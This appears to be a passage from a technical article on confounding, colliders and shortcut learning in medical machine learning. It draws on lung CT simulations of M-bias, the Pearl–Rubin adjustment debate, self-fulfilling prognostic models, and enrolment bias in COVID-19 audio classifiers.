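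Deleting the defining words would destroy word order, which matters to a language model, so the researchers replaced those words with a blank marker during training and penalised propensity scores outside the margin. They gave the trained model the full text when estimating the effect. The proof no longer applies, but the method worked fairly well on Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. Between 87% and 98% of the scores fell inside the margin, compared with 2% to 6% for an earlier method that, like Dragonnet, trains outcome and propensity outputs together. With a binary outcome and strong confounding, masking reduced the bias from 0.23 to 0.10.

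In a real application, they asked whether cautious wording in complaints to an American financial regulator affected how often companies responded on time. The raw difference was $-3.3$ percentage points. Masking reduced the difference to $-0.6$ points, with an interval from $-3.5$ to $2.3$, so confounding may explain the apparent effect of cautious wording.

Using a satellite image from before the project is similar to masking, because it excludes the new road. But it can't restore overlap if the older landscape already determined who received aid.

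### Reweighting a classifier's training examples

Similar weights can discourage a classifier from relying on a spurious cue. Each example with label $y$ and cue $b$ receives the weight $1/P(b \mid y)$ to make the cue independent of the label in the training data.

Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a set of photographs appear over water, and 95% of the landbirds over land. A waterbird over water gets a weight of $1/0.95 \approx 1.05$, and a waterbird over land gets $1/0.05 = 20$. Each photograph whose background does not match its label therefore counts 19 times as much as one whose background does. After weighting, half of each kind of bird is over water, so the background alone no longer helps to predict the label. Wang and colleagues reweighted their test radiographs on the same principle.

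Like the corrections for brain scans, reweighting requires every label to occur with every cue, and it removes only part of the association between label and cue if the cue is recorded with errors.

A large network can also undermine reweighting by memorising the few photographs that contradict the shortcut. With 1,000 waterbirds, there are only 50 such photographs, though they make up half of that class's weight. Once the network fits every training example perfectly, the total error is zero whatever the weights are, so the weights no longer favour one solution over another. Reweighting therefore tends to need early stopping or a penalty on the network's parameters to prevent memorisation.

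## Lung cancer scans: a collider inside the input image

Reweighting and control variables can help only if the analyst should adjust for what the image shows. In *Eliminating biasing signals in lung cancer images for prognosis predictions*, a group in Utrecht led by Wouter van Amsterdam constructed a case in which adjusting for the whole image is a mistake, because the scans show each tumour's size, which is a collider.

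### Real scans and simulated patients

The group started with 1,018 chest CT scans on which up to four radiologists had outlined 2,609 nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. In each slice of a nodule they measured its size and its heterogeneity, which is how much the brightness varies inside the outline. They then simulated patients from three equations:

$$\text{size} = \text{aggressiveness} - \text{fitness} + \text{noise}$$

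$$P(\text{treatment}) = \mathrm{logistic}(\text{fitness} - 0.5 + \text{noise})$$

$$\text{survival} = \text{treatment} - \text{heterogeneity} - 2 \times \text{aggressiveness} - 0.5 + \text{noise}$$

Doctors give the more intensive treatment mostly to patients who seem fit. Fit patients also have better immune systems, which keep their tumours smaller. Aggressive tumours grow larger and shorten survival. Fitness and aggressiveness are independent normal variables with variance 0.5, and nobody records either. The treatment adds exactly 1 to every patient's survival, which is measured on an arbitrary scale.

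The group simulated 3,000 patients for training and 1,000 for validation. It assigned each patient the real slice whose size and heterogeneity were closest to the simulated values, so the images had the intended associations with treatment and survival.

The only back-door path in the graph runs through size:

$$\text{treatment} \leftarrow \text{fitness} \rightarrow \text{size} \leftarrow \text{aggressiveness} \rightarrow \text{survival}.$$

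Two arrows meet at tumour size, so the path between treatment and survival that runs through size is closed, and a plain comparison of treated and untreated patients gives the right answer. Holding size fixed links fitness to aggressiveness and opens the path treatment ← fitness – aggressiveness → survival. (The paper's text swaps the symbols for the two hidden variables at this point, but its graph and equations are clear.) Epidemiologists call the result M-bias because the graph looks like the letter M when drawn with the two hidden causes at the top. The tumour reaches its size before treatment starts, so an analyst who adjusts for everything that precedes treatment will adjust for size too.

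### Calculating the bias

If a fit patient and a frail patient have tumours of the same size, the fit patient's tumour is probably more aggressive, because it reached that size despite an immune system that should have kept it small. Treated patients tend to be fit, so at any given tumour size they tend to have more aggressive tumours than untreated patients.

A linear regression of survival on treatment $T$ and exact size $S$ shows how much this matters. Write $F$ for fitness. The covariance of survival with size, leaving out the treatment's contribution, is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, and the coefficient on treatment works out as

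$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(F,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)\,\mathrm{Var}(T) - \mathrm{Cov}(F,T)^2}.$$

The equations imply that about 39% of patients receive the treatment (the paper's text says roughly half), which makes $\mathrm{Var}(T)$ about 0.238. $\mathrm{Cov}(F,T)$ is about 0.106 and $\mathrm{Var}(S)$ is 1.0025, so the estimate is

$$1 - \frac{0.106}{0.239 - 0.011} \approx 0.53.$$

At a given tumour size, treated patients' tumours are about 0.23 units more aggressive. Each unit of aggressiveness reduces survival by 2 units, so the regression underestimates the treatment's true benefit of 1 by 0.47.

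A network can't measure size perfectly from a scan, and this error reduces the bias because the analyst conditions less completely on a collider measured with noise. Noise in a confounder would instead leave some of the bias in place. Noise in size with a variance of about 0.32 would raise the estimate from 0.53 to 0.65. The Utrecht group got 0.65 from a regression after adding noise to size and heterogeneity to match their network's measurement error.

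An earlier version of the work, *Controlling for Biasing Signals in Images for Prognostic Models* (van Amsterdam and Eijkemans, 2019), had a stronger link between fitness and treatment and therefore more bias. The regression gave 0.42 and an ordinary network gave 0.41.

### The better forecast gives the worse estimate

| Model | Information used | Squared error for survival | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
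| Regression | treatment | 2.74 | 1.02 |
| Regression | treatment, noisy size and heterogeneity | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| Regression | treatment, noisy heterogeneity | 1.99 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary network | treatment, whole scan | 1.83 | 0.66 |
| Corrected network | treatment, scan without size | 2.23 | 1.02 |

The ordinary network predicts survival better than the corrected one but estimates the treatment effect much less accurately, in both cases because it uses size. Aggressiveness contributes a variance of 2 to survival, and knowing the exact size reduces that to 1, so training on squared error strongly favours reading size from the scan. Once size is in the model, treatment also carries information about aggressiveness, so the network's coefficient on treatment reflects both aggressiveness and the effect of treatment. The estimate of 0.66 is correct as a measure of how much longer treated patients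 lived than untreated patients with similar scans, but wrong as a forecast of what would happen if doctors changed a patient's treatment.

The difference could easily reverse a decision. Suppose the side effects of the intensive treatment are as bad for patients as losing 0.8 units of survival. A doctor who relied on the ordinary network would withhold the treatment from everyone, although it is worth having. Validation on past patients would not reveal the mistake, because the ordinary network has the lower error on them.

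An analyst who wanted only the average effect could ignore the scan and estimate it as 1.02. The scan is useful for individual prognosis because heterogeneity affects survival, and conditioning on heterogeneity opens no biasing path. However, it is difficult to use heterogeneity from the scan without also using size.

### Removing size from the last layer

The last layer of the Utrecht network has six units, and its prediction is a weighted sum of their outputs and the treatment. This makes the last step an ordinary linear regression, from which an analyst can drop a variable. The correction puts size into one unit so that there is something to drop:

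1. The first unit learns to output the measured size. Its squared error joins the loss.
2. At every training step, a linear regression tries to predict size from the other five units. The loss grows by however much this regression improves on simply guessing the average size.
3. After training, the researchers freeze the network, discard the first unit, and regress survival on the treatment and the remaining five.

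The total loss is the sum of the error for survival, the error for size and the penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{survival}} + L_{\text{size}} + \max\big(0,\ \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{average}} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{regression}}\big).$$

Without the penalty, discarding the first unit would achieve little, because the other five would also carry information about size as long as size helped predict survival.

The corrected network's estimate was 1.02. Its error was 2.23, compared with 2.74 for a model without the scan and 1.99 for the best model that leaves out size, so it achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. The penalty may explain some of the shortfall. The group trained the network on batches of 40 patients. In a batch that small, a regression on five units explains around 13% of the variation in size by chance, so the penalty keeps altering units that are already independent of size.

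Unlike the adversarial training for brain scans, this penalty removes only linear dependence. The group tested whether that was enough by measuring size on the wrong scale. In one simulation, the nodule's diameter mattered but the network received its volume. In another, volume mattered but the network received diameter. The estimates were 0.99 and 1.02, which is better than the penalty guarantees. If size were a standard normal variable and the researchers recorded its cube, a unit could be uncorrelated with the recorded value and still account for 40% of the variance in size. The network apparently learned no such units, though a network trained on other data might.

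Random errors in the recorded size should do less harm. If the errors are unrelated to the scan, a unit that is uncorrelated with the recorded size is also uncorrelated with the true size.

### What the correction takes for granted

The researchers have to know the causal graph, because the scans and survival times alone can't show that size is a collider, and the same three steps would worsen the estimate if size were a confounder. They also have to be able to measure the collider, because the first unit needs it as a training target. Size is easy to measure because radiologists already outline tumours. For several known colliders, the group suggests reserving one unit for each.

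The other useful features must also be independent of the collider. If heterogeneous tumours grew larger, heterogeneity would be correlated with size, and the penalty would rule out a unit that simply measured heterogeneity. A unit could satisfy the penalty by subtracting some multiple of size from heterogeneity, but size depends on fitness and aggressiveness, so the subtraction would bring back part of the bias.

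In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2021) screened about 5,000 papers and found 13, including this one, with methods for predicting outcomes under a chosen treatment. They describe this paper's causal structure as the simplest possible. The treatment is unconfounded and no feature of the scan changes how well it works, so the method estimates only an average effect. They also warn that a second, unmeasured collider in the scan could bias the estimate.

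If the data included fitness, the correction would be unnecessary. Fitness lies on the open path between treatment and aggressiveness, so adjusting for it closes the path whether or not the model includes size. The network could then use the entire scan, which would lower its prediction error. Cancer doctors routinely score how well patients manage daily life, so a study of real patients might have a usable, if noisy, measure of fitness.

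### Weighting on the scan balances the wrong thing

Inverse propensity weighting would not avoid the problem. A network would predict treatment from these scans better than chance, because fit patients have smaller tumours and receive the treatment more often. This accuracy would look like evidence of confounding by size. Even with perfect propensity scores, weighting estimates the same quantity as a flexible regression on the scan. In the simulation, treated patients live about 0.53 units longer than untreated ones at every exact tumour size, so the weighted and doubly robust estimates are also about 0.53.

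The weights would even pass the usual check. Before weighting, the treated patients have smaller tumours on average, while aggressiveness is the same in both groups. After weighting, tumour size is the same in both groups, but the treated patients have more aggressive tumours. An analyst who can see size but not aggressiveness would think that weighting had made the groups more comparable.

With a large sample, the estimate depends on which variables go into the propensity score, and the method doesn't determine which ones to include. *Understanding Propensity Scores*, a section of a textbook on causality, therefore treats the method as a way to handle finite samples that adds little to the theory of which effects the data can identify.

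### Rubin, Pearl and the seat belts

Statisticians had argued about this kind of variable for a decade before it appeared in a neural network. Rubin (2008) said that researchers should design an observational study to approximate a randomised experiment, without looking at the outcomes, and should often reject a dataset that lacks key covariates or overlap. Rubin and his collaborator Paul Rosenbaum advised analysts to balance every pre-treatment variable they had, as random assignment does on average.

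Ian Shrier asked in a letter to *Statistics in Medicine* whether propensity scores could leave an estimate more biased than no adjustment. Pearl (2008) took up the question in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score* because he thought Rubin's reply had not answered it. In his later account of the exchange, *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis*, Pearl (2009) answered yes and gave the M-shaped graph as the proof. He wrote that Rubin had dismissed leaving out an observed covariate as "nonscientific ad hockery".

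Pearl took his main example from Rubin's own work on American tobacco litigation, where seat-belt use was among the variables to balance when estimating the effect of smoking on lung disease. Wearing a seat belt causes neither smoking nor lung disease. It may reflect a person's attitudes to social norms, which affect smoking, and to health, which affect lung disease. If the two attitudes are independent, seat-belt use is a collider, and adjusting for it introduces bias. Pearl conceded that pure cases are probably rare, but he thought that many recorded variables, such as home ownership or club membership, are symptoms of several hidden causes and could introduce bias in the same way.

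Gelman (2009), in *Resolving disputes between J. Pearl and D. Rubin on causal inference*, sided mostly with Rubin, his former teacher. He doubted that any link in social science is exactly zero, and preferred to include every pre-treatment predictor and then model any remaining problems. He also argued that if the average effect can be estimated, errors in the estimates for separate groups, such as people with and without seat belts, should cancel when the analyst averages over them. If they don't, he added, the analyst must be missing some prior information.

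In the lung simulation, the estimated effect is about 0.47 too low at every tumour size, so the errors don't cancel. The missing information is that fitness and aggressiveness are independent, which is an assumption built into the graph that can't be confirmed from the recorded data. Weighting on the scan also doesn't reproduce an experiment, because a randomised trial would balance size, fitness and aggressiveness together, whereas weighting balances size but makes aggressiveness less balanced. Pearl was right that adjusting for a pre-treatment variable can do harm, but the simulation doesn't show how much harm it usually does.

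### How large M-bias usually is

Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, worked this out for linear models in which every variable has variance 1. Let $a$ and $b$ be the effects of one hidden cause on the treatment and the collider, and $c$ and $d$ the effects of the other on the collider and the outcome. If the treatment does nothing, the estimate without adjustment is zero, as it should be. With adjustment it is

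$$-\frac{abcd}{1-(ab)^2}.$$

The bias is a product of four numbers below 1, so it shrinks quickly as they get smaller. If all four are 0.2, the bias is $-0.0016$. Ignoring an ordinary confounder with effects of 0.2 on the treatment and the outcome causes a bias of 0.04, which is 25 times as large in magnitude.

The lung simulation fits the same formula. On the standardised scale, the four links have strengths of about 0.31, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.79, which gives a bias of 0.127, or 0.47 in the original units. The two links into tumour size are as strong as they can be, since fitness and aggressiveness together determine size almost exactly. If all four links were 0.3, the estimated effect would be about 0.97 instead of 0.53. A real tumour's size also depends on other things, such as how long it grew before anyone found it, so the bias in a real study of this kind would probably be much smaller.

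Other studies of tabular data also found that M-bias is usually small. Ding and Miratrix cite Liu and colleagues, who simulated large patient studies and found little M-bias in most of 178 scenarios unless the collider was very strongly linked to the hidden causes. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that M-bias typically changes an estimate by less than 5%, but by 10% to 25% when the causes interact or the variables are very common. A collider that the treatment and the outcome influence directly can cause about as much bias as confounding.

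None of these studies measured how strong the links are in medical images, and a scan may show several colliders at once.

Ding and Miratrix also doubt that the exact M-shape is common. One published example asks whether a class of antidepressants affects lung cancer, with heart disease as the collider and depression and smoking as its causes. But depression may well make people more likely to smoke, which would open a back-door path even without adjustment. The seat-belt example has the same problem, since income and family background could shape both attitudes. If the two hidden causes have a correlation of 0.2 and the links $a$, $b$ and $c$ are also 0.2, adjusting for the collider reduces the total bias by 29%.

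Leaving a collider out of the model does not prevent bias if the data were selected on it. Gorbach and colleagues describe a study of whether very premature birth affects a child's risk of type 1 diabetes, which included only children of mothers without diabetes. The mother's social circumstances may influence both her diabetes and the timing of the birth, while her genes influence both her diabetes and the child's. The mother's diabetes is then the collider in an M-shaped causal graph, and the researchers conditioned on it when they chose the families.

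### When size also guides the treatment

In practice, doctors look at the scan before choosing between surgery, radiotherapy and drugs, because the choice depends on the stage of the cancer, which depends partly on the size of the tumour. If size also directly affects survival, it is a confounder as well as a collider. Pearl calls this graph a butterfly. Ignoring size leaves the confounding in place, but adjusting for it opens the path between fitness and aggressiveness.

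Write $e$ for the direct effect of size on treatment and $f$ for its direct effect on survival. Ding and Miratrix show that the bias is $abf + cde + ef$ without adjustment and $-abcd/(1-(ab+e)^2)$ with it. Some values, again for a treatment that does nothing:

| Links to the hidden causes ($a$, $b$, $c$, $d$) | Direct links from size ($e$, $f$) | Bias without adjustment | Bias with adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
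| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.056 | −0.002 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.082 | −0.164 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.306 | −0.230 |

Adjustment gives much less bias in the second row and more in the third, and both choices are biased when the direct links exist. When Ding and Miratrix set all six links equal, adjustment gave the smaller bias across 75% of the possible values. When they let the direct links differ from the rest, it did so across 71%. These percentages are shares of an area on a graph, so they equal the probability that adjustment helps only if every combination of links is equally likely in practice. Weak links are probably more common than very strong ones, which favours adjustment further.

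In *Reply to Professor Pearl's Comment*, Ding and Miratrix (2015) maintained that adjustment is more likely to help than hurt, but agreed that analysts should check for material bias where they can. That seems a reasonable default for a variable whose role is unclear. It also counts against using the Utrecht correction unchanged on real lung patients. Removing size would eliminate the M-bias, which may be small, but leave the confounding by stage, which is probably large. Recording fitness would again be the better solution, because adjusting for both fitness and size closes every back-door path in the butterfly.

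### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

The ordinary network got the treatment effect wrong. Many prognostic models in medicine forecast how a patient will do under current care, without estimating a treatment effect, and doctors then use the forecast to decide who gets treated.

Using a model's forecasts to choose treatments can harm patients even if the forecasts are accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some patients the side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment.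 But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it was helping.

Some invented numbers show what the centre would see. Half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and radiotherapy makes no difference to them:

| | Everyone treated | Only good forecasts treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
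| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes one patient in ten to die early, yet the model's AUC rises because patients with a poor forecast now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working well.

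Suppose a hospital used to treat everyone but now treats only patients with a good forecast, and the treatment helps patients with good and poor forecasts alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that the AUC then never falls, even though patients with a poor forecast have lost a useful treatment. The AUC can also fall when a model helps patients. If nobody received a drug before and the model directs it to high-risk patients, a drop in AUC means that the drug is preventing the outcomes the model predicted. A hospital might see that drop and withdraw a useful model.

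Calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual rates, also can't show whether introducing a model helped or harmed patients. In the example, the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival and 30% of them survive, so a calibration check would reveal that something had changed. But the model would also fail the check if survival had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model which is calibrated both before and after its introduction has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

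The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy that treated either everyone or no one. Real policies vary from patient to patient, and the theorems don't show how often harm occurs. The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on those assumptions. It recommends a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or other caregivers and compares how all their patients fare. The paper also notes that European and American guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrates on predictive performance, the measure that misled the imaginary cancer centre.

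*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a plausible hypothetical example. A hospital denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. This would exclude some patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. More of them would die without ECMO, and if ECMO improved enough to save them, the hospital's records would not show it because none of them would have received it.

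Retraining the model on those records would reinforce the forecast. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients would supply the missing outcomes, but doctors probably chose to treat them because they seemed unusually fit, and fitness would then confound the comparison.

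## COVID-19 recordings: a collider created by who enrolled

In the lung simulation, the collider was visible in the scan. In a study of volunteers, it can be the decision to take part.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers hoped that a phone could detect infection from the sound of a cough or a voice. As part of the British government's response, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested the idea on recordings from 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had tested positive by PCR, the standard laboratory test. In a 2023 preprint of the study, they counted 93 earlier papers that had reported evidence that such detection was possible. Of these, 44 reported scores above 0.90 on AUC or a similar measure.

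The volunteers recorded themselves on their own phones or computers. They read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, and coughed once and then three times in a row. They also reported their symptoms.

### Two ways into the study

*A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19* (Budd, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes two channels through which volunteers were recruited. One was REACT-1, a survey that invited randomly chosen people in England to take a swab test at home. The other was the national Test and Trace service, where most people took a test because they had symptoms, had met an infected person or had tested positive on a rapid test. A random survey finds few infected people, so the organisers recruited more of them through Test and Trace, at first mainly inviting people who had tested positive.

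Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, counted the volunteers who had joined by late November 2021:

| Recruitment channel | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

The recruitment channel alone was enough to guess the test result correctly for 97% of these people. Symptoms were nearly as informative, since 97% of the infected volunteers reported some, compared with 23% of the others. Among people with symptoms who were tested at Test and Trace, those who tested negative were much less likely to take part than those who tested positive. The median age of the infected volunteers was also 12 years lower than that of the others.

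### How enrolment strengthened the link between symptoms and infection

Infection and symptoms both influenced whether a person enrolled, and infection also causes symptoms that change how a person sounds:

$$\text{infection} \rightarrow \text{enrolment} \leftarrow \text{symptoms}, \qquad \text{infection} \rightarrow \text{symptoms} \rightarrow \text{sound}.$$

Enrolment is a collider, and a study that uses only volunteers conditions on it. In Berkson's hospital example, conditioning on a collider made one disease seem to protect against another. Here it strengthened the existing link between symptoms and infection, because most participants recruited through Test and Trace had both, while most recruited through REACT-1 had neither.

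Coppock and colleagues compared the volunteers with an illustrative general population in which 2% of people are infected. In that population, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people have symptoms.

| | Volunteers, infected | Volunteers, not infected | Population, infected | Population, not infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 33.4% | 17.5% | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| No symptoms | 1.3% | 47.8% | 0.7% | 78.4% |

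The correlation between symptoms and infection is 0.66 among the volunteers and 0.15 in the population. Only part of this difference is distortion, because a correlation also depends on how many people are infected, and about 35% of the volunteers were. If 35% of the general population were infected and the symptom rates stayed at 65% and 20%, the correlation would be about 0.45.

The odds of infection (the chance of being infected divided by the chance of not being infected) separate the two effects. For people with a given characteristic $x$, such as having symptoms,

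$$\text{odds among volunteers} = \text{odds in the population} \times \frac{P(\text{enrol} \mid \text{infected}, x)}{P(\text{enrol} \mid \text{not infected}, x)}.$$

From the table's figures, the last ratio is about 29 for people with symptoms and 3 for people without. Because these ratios differ, the odds of infection among the volunteers are about 70 times as high for people with symptoms as for people without, compared with only 7 times in the population. If the ratios had been equal, the study would still have contained a larger share of infected people than the population, so the network's probabilities would have been too high for the general population, but its ranking of people would have been unaffected.

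The AUC doesn't depend on how many people are infected, so comparing it between groups also isolates the distortion caused by who enrolled. A single yes-or-no question about symptoms has an AUC of 0.85 among the volunteers and 0.73 in the general population. Enrollment would raise the AUC of a network that could detect illness from a voice by about as much.

Enrolment can also link infection to things it doesn't cause. Age is the clearest example, and a network can probably infer it from a voice. Coppock and colleagues warn that symptoms with no connection to COVID-19 can become associated with it in the same way.

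### Why held-out data from the same source hide the bias

Researchers usually test a network on held-out data, which are examples it was not trained on. This detects memorisation, because a network that has only memorised its training examples will do badly on new ones. But if researchers draw the held-out examples at random from the same volunteers, the enrolment ratios match those in the training data, so a network that treats anyone who sounds ill as infected will do as well on the held-out data as it did in training.

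Coppock and colleagues fixed their analysis plan and most of their test sets in advance. Their best results came from a transformer pretrained on over two million audio clips, which they trained further on the spoken sentence:

| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random split of all volunteers | 0.846 |
| Volunteers who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.818 |
| Languages, ethnic groups and places absent from training | 0.800 |
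| Matched on age, sex, symptoms and recruitment channel | 0.619 |
| The same matching, for volunteers who joined after 29 November 2021 | 0.621 |

The second and third rows are harder tests than a random split, but the people in them had enrolled through the same two channels. Good results there are therefore weaker evidence that the network generalises than many researchers would think. By the end of November 2021, Test and Trace was inviting people whatever their result, but its users had still mostly sought a test for a reason. The network's apparent success mostly disappeared once the infected and uninfected groups had the same symptoms.

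Pigoli and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a logistic regression that used the volunteers' details but no audio. Its AUC was 0.95 on a random split, higher than any audio model's, and 0.59 on the matched set.

Testing on a dataset somebody else collected is more demanding. De Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, trained four networks on two public collections, Coswara and COUGHVID. The best AUC within a single collection was 0.82, but when they trained on one and tested on the other, AUCs ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. They also cite earlier work by Islam and colleagues, in which AUCs fell from 0.92 and 0.93 within the collections to 0.53 and 0.57 across them.

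De Brito and colleagues had balanced age and sex in both collections. However, their uninfected group included only healthy people, so a network could still score well by detecting illness in general. The collections also differ in their recording conditions and in how they established infection, so enrolment is unlikely to explain the whole drop. A high score across collections would not rule out the bias either, because two studies can recruit in the same way. In another large collection, COVID-19 Sounds, 84% of infected people had symptoms, compared with 49% of the others.

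### Training on matched data

The matched test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected people. Coppock and colleagues also built a matched training set, with 2,599 people in each group, to see whether a network would learn a better signal if symptoms no longer predicted infection. With this training set, the AUC on the matched test set rose from 0.619 to 0.635, well within the margin of error. On the matched volunteers who joined later, it fell from 0.621 to 0.604.

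This experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers matched the training set on age, sex, smoking and several symptoms and lung conditions, but not on the recruitment channel. During training, the network could therefore still have used any audible difference between the people from Test and Trace and those from REACT-1 as a shortcut. That shortcut would have been useless on the matched test set, where the channel was balanced. The matched training set was also a fifth the size of the main one, so the network had fewer examples from which to learn a faint signal.

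The same problem was more extreme in the main training set, where everyone from Test and Trace was infected. Pigoli and colleagues had put all 962 uninfected people from Test and Trace into the test set to check whether the channel was a confounder. *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the channel alone predicts infection in that training set with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.50 after matching. It adds that this doesn't prove that audio networks use the channel, since they could do so only if it left traces in the sound.

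### Whether matching on symptoms is fair

Matching on age removes an association that infection did not cause. But COVID-19 does make people cough, so a network that recognises the cough has detected a real effect of the disease. Matching on symptoms removes this signal along with the exaggeration that enrolment added, and 0.619 therefore underestimates how much a recording reveals about infection.

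Coppock and colleagues asked whether a recording contains any information that the person could not simply report. They wanted a signal beyond symptoms because asking people about a cough is easier than training a network to infer one from sound, and because reported symptoms also influence who enrols, so the link between symptoms and infection is likely to change from one study to the next. They acknowledge exceptions, such as passive monitoring and people who have a reason to lie about their symptoms.

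As with the hip radiographs, some of the drop in AUC could also come from a harder comparison, since 93% of both groups in the matched test set had symptoms. When the researchers computed the AUC separately in 88 subgroups of people with the same age band, sex and symptoms, nearly all the results were compatible with the low score of 0.62.

### A simulated general population

Coppock and colleagues estimated how well the network would do in ordinary screening by resampling their test recordings to resemble the general population. In the resampled set, 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, and both groups had the same mix of ages and sexes.

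| Information used | AUC (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Recording | 0.733 (0.717–0.748) |
| Symptoms and personal details | 0.757 (0.743–0.771) |
| Both | 0.787 (0.772–0.801) |

The recording did about as well as the single question of whether a person has any symptoms, which has an AUC of 0.73 at these symptom rates. A fuller questionnaire did slightly better. Symptoms outperformed recordings by a wider margin in COVID-19 Sounds, with an AUC of 0.81 compared with 0.68.

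The third row fits the paper's title less well. Adding the recording to the questionnaire raised the AUC by 0.03, which is a small improvement but too large to be chance. But it may be an overestimate, because the resampling did not balance the recruitment channel. Most of the infected people in the simulated population probably still came from Test and Trace and most of the others from REACT-1, so the recording could help by carrying some trace of how a person was recruited.

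Coppock and colleagues also asked whether such a gain would matter in practice. Suppose that an infected person who isolates prevents $R$ further infections, and that isolating anyone does as much harm as $\varepsilon$ infections. If a share $\pi$ of people are infected, the net benefit per person screened is

$$\pi (R-\varepsilon) \times \text{sensitivity} - (1-\pi)\,\varepsilon \times (1-\text{specificity}).$$

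The yes-or-no question about symptoms has a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.80. If 2% of people are infected, screening 1,000 people isolates 13 infected and 196 uninfected people. With $R=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, the benefit is equivalent to preventing about 9 infections. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the screening does more harm than good. When the researchers varied the prevalence and the assumed harms, the questionnaire was sometimes better alone and sometimes better with the recording. The title's claim of "no evidence" is reasonable if it refers to this practical benefit, but too strong if it means that recordings add no information.

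### What remains in the recordings

An AUC of 0.62 after matching is still better than chance. It could come from a real effect of the virus on the voice, or from unrecorded confounders such as background noise. Coppock and colleagues tried two ways to tell these apart.

In the first, they used a deliberately weak classifier to find recordings that might contain a confounder. They summarised each recording by up to 14 numbers, which describe the main ways in which uninfected people's recordings differ. With 14 numbers, such a classifier could only just reliably tell coughs from laughter, so they assumed that it was too crude to detect COVID-19. They then removed every test recording that it had classified correctly, reasoning that it must have used a confounder. Removing these recordings lowered the main network's balanced accuracy from 0.59 to 0.51.

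This test is hard to interpret because a person who is easy for one classifier to label is often easy for another, so removing the first classifier's successes would lower the second one's score even without confounding. When the researchers let the weak classifier use more numbers and removed more recordings, the network's accuracy fell below chance, as one would expect if only the difficult cases remained.

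In the second test, Coppock and colleagues replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. If the signal came only from the virus, the AUC should have dropped to 0.50. The AUC of a classifier simpler than the main network fell from 0.60 to 0.55. The researchers attribute the remaining 0.05 above 0.50 to unrecorded confounders. Another possible explanation is that COVID-19 and other illnesses both make people hoarse, so the replacement recordings would also tend to be hoarse. The researchers call the results of both tests inconclusive.

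Some of the signal may come from symptoms that the volunteers reported but the researchers did not match on. The matching covered coughs, sore throats, blocked noses and shortness of breath, but left out fever, fatigue and loss of smell or taste. This could explain why Pigoli and colleagues' regression, which used no audio, reached 0.59 on matched people, almost the same as the 0.60 they got from audio with the simpler classifier.

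On the matched test set, the main network's AUC was 0.62 for the spoken sentence and 0.56 for a single cough. A sentence contains more information about the voice than a cough does, and it also reveals more about who is speaking.

### Later audio studies

*SympCoughNet* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) argues against controlling for symptoms during training because doing so leaves too little data and may push a network towards other confounders. This is a fair concern, given the small matched training set. On the UK data, the paper's own network had an AUC of 0.95 when given both a cough and a list of symptoms, compared with 0.81 for the cough alone.

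Lin and colleagues' test set had the same enrolment bias as their training data, and Pigoli and colleagues' regression also achieved 0.95 without sound. But the combined network was right for 89% of people, while a small network given only the symptoms was right for 82%, so the sound seems to have added information, though this may have been the speaker's age or a trace of the recruitment channel. The combined network's AUC was lower among people who shared a symptom, at 0.72 for those with a fever and 0.64 for those who had lost their sense of taste.

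Newer pretrained models have not detected a stronger signal. He et al. tried three on the matched UK test set and got AUCs between 0.54 and 0.58. They kept the models fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, whereas Coppock et al. had retrained their whole network. Because the training differed, scores lower than Coppock et al.'s don't show that the newer models are worse.

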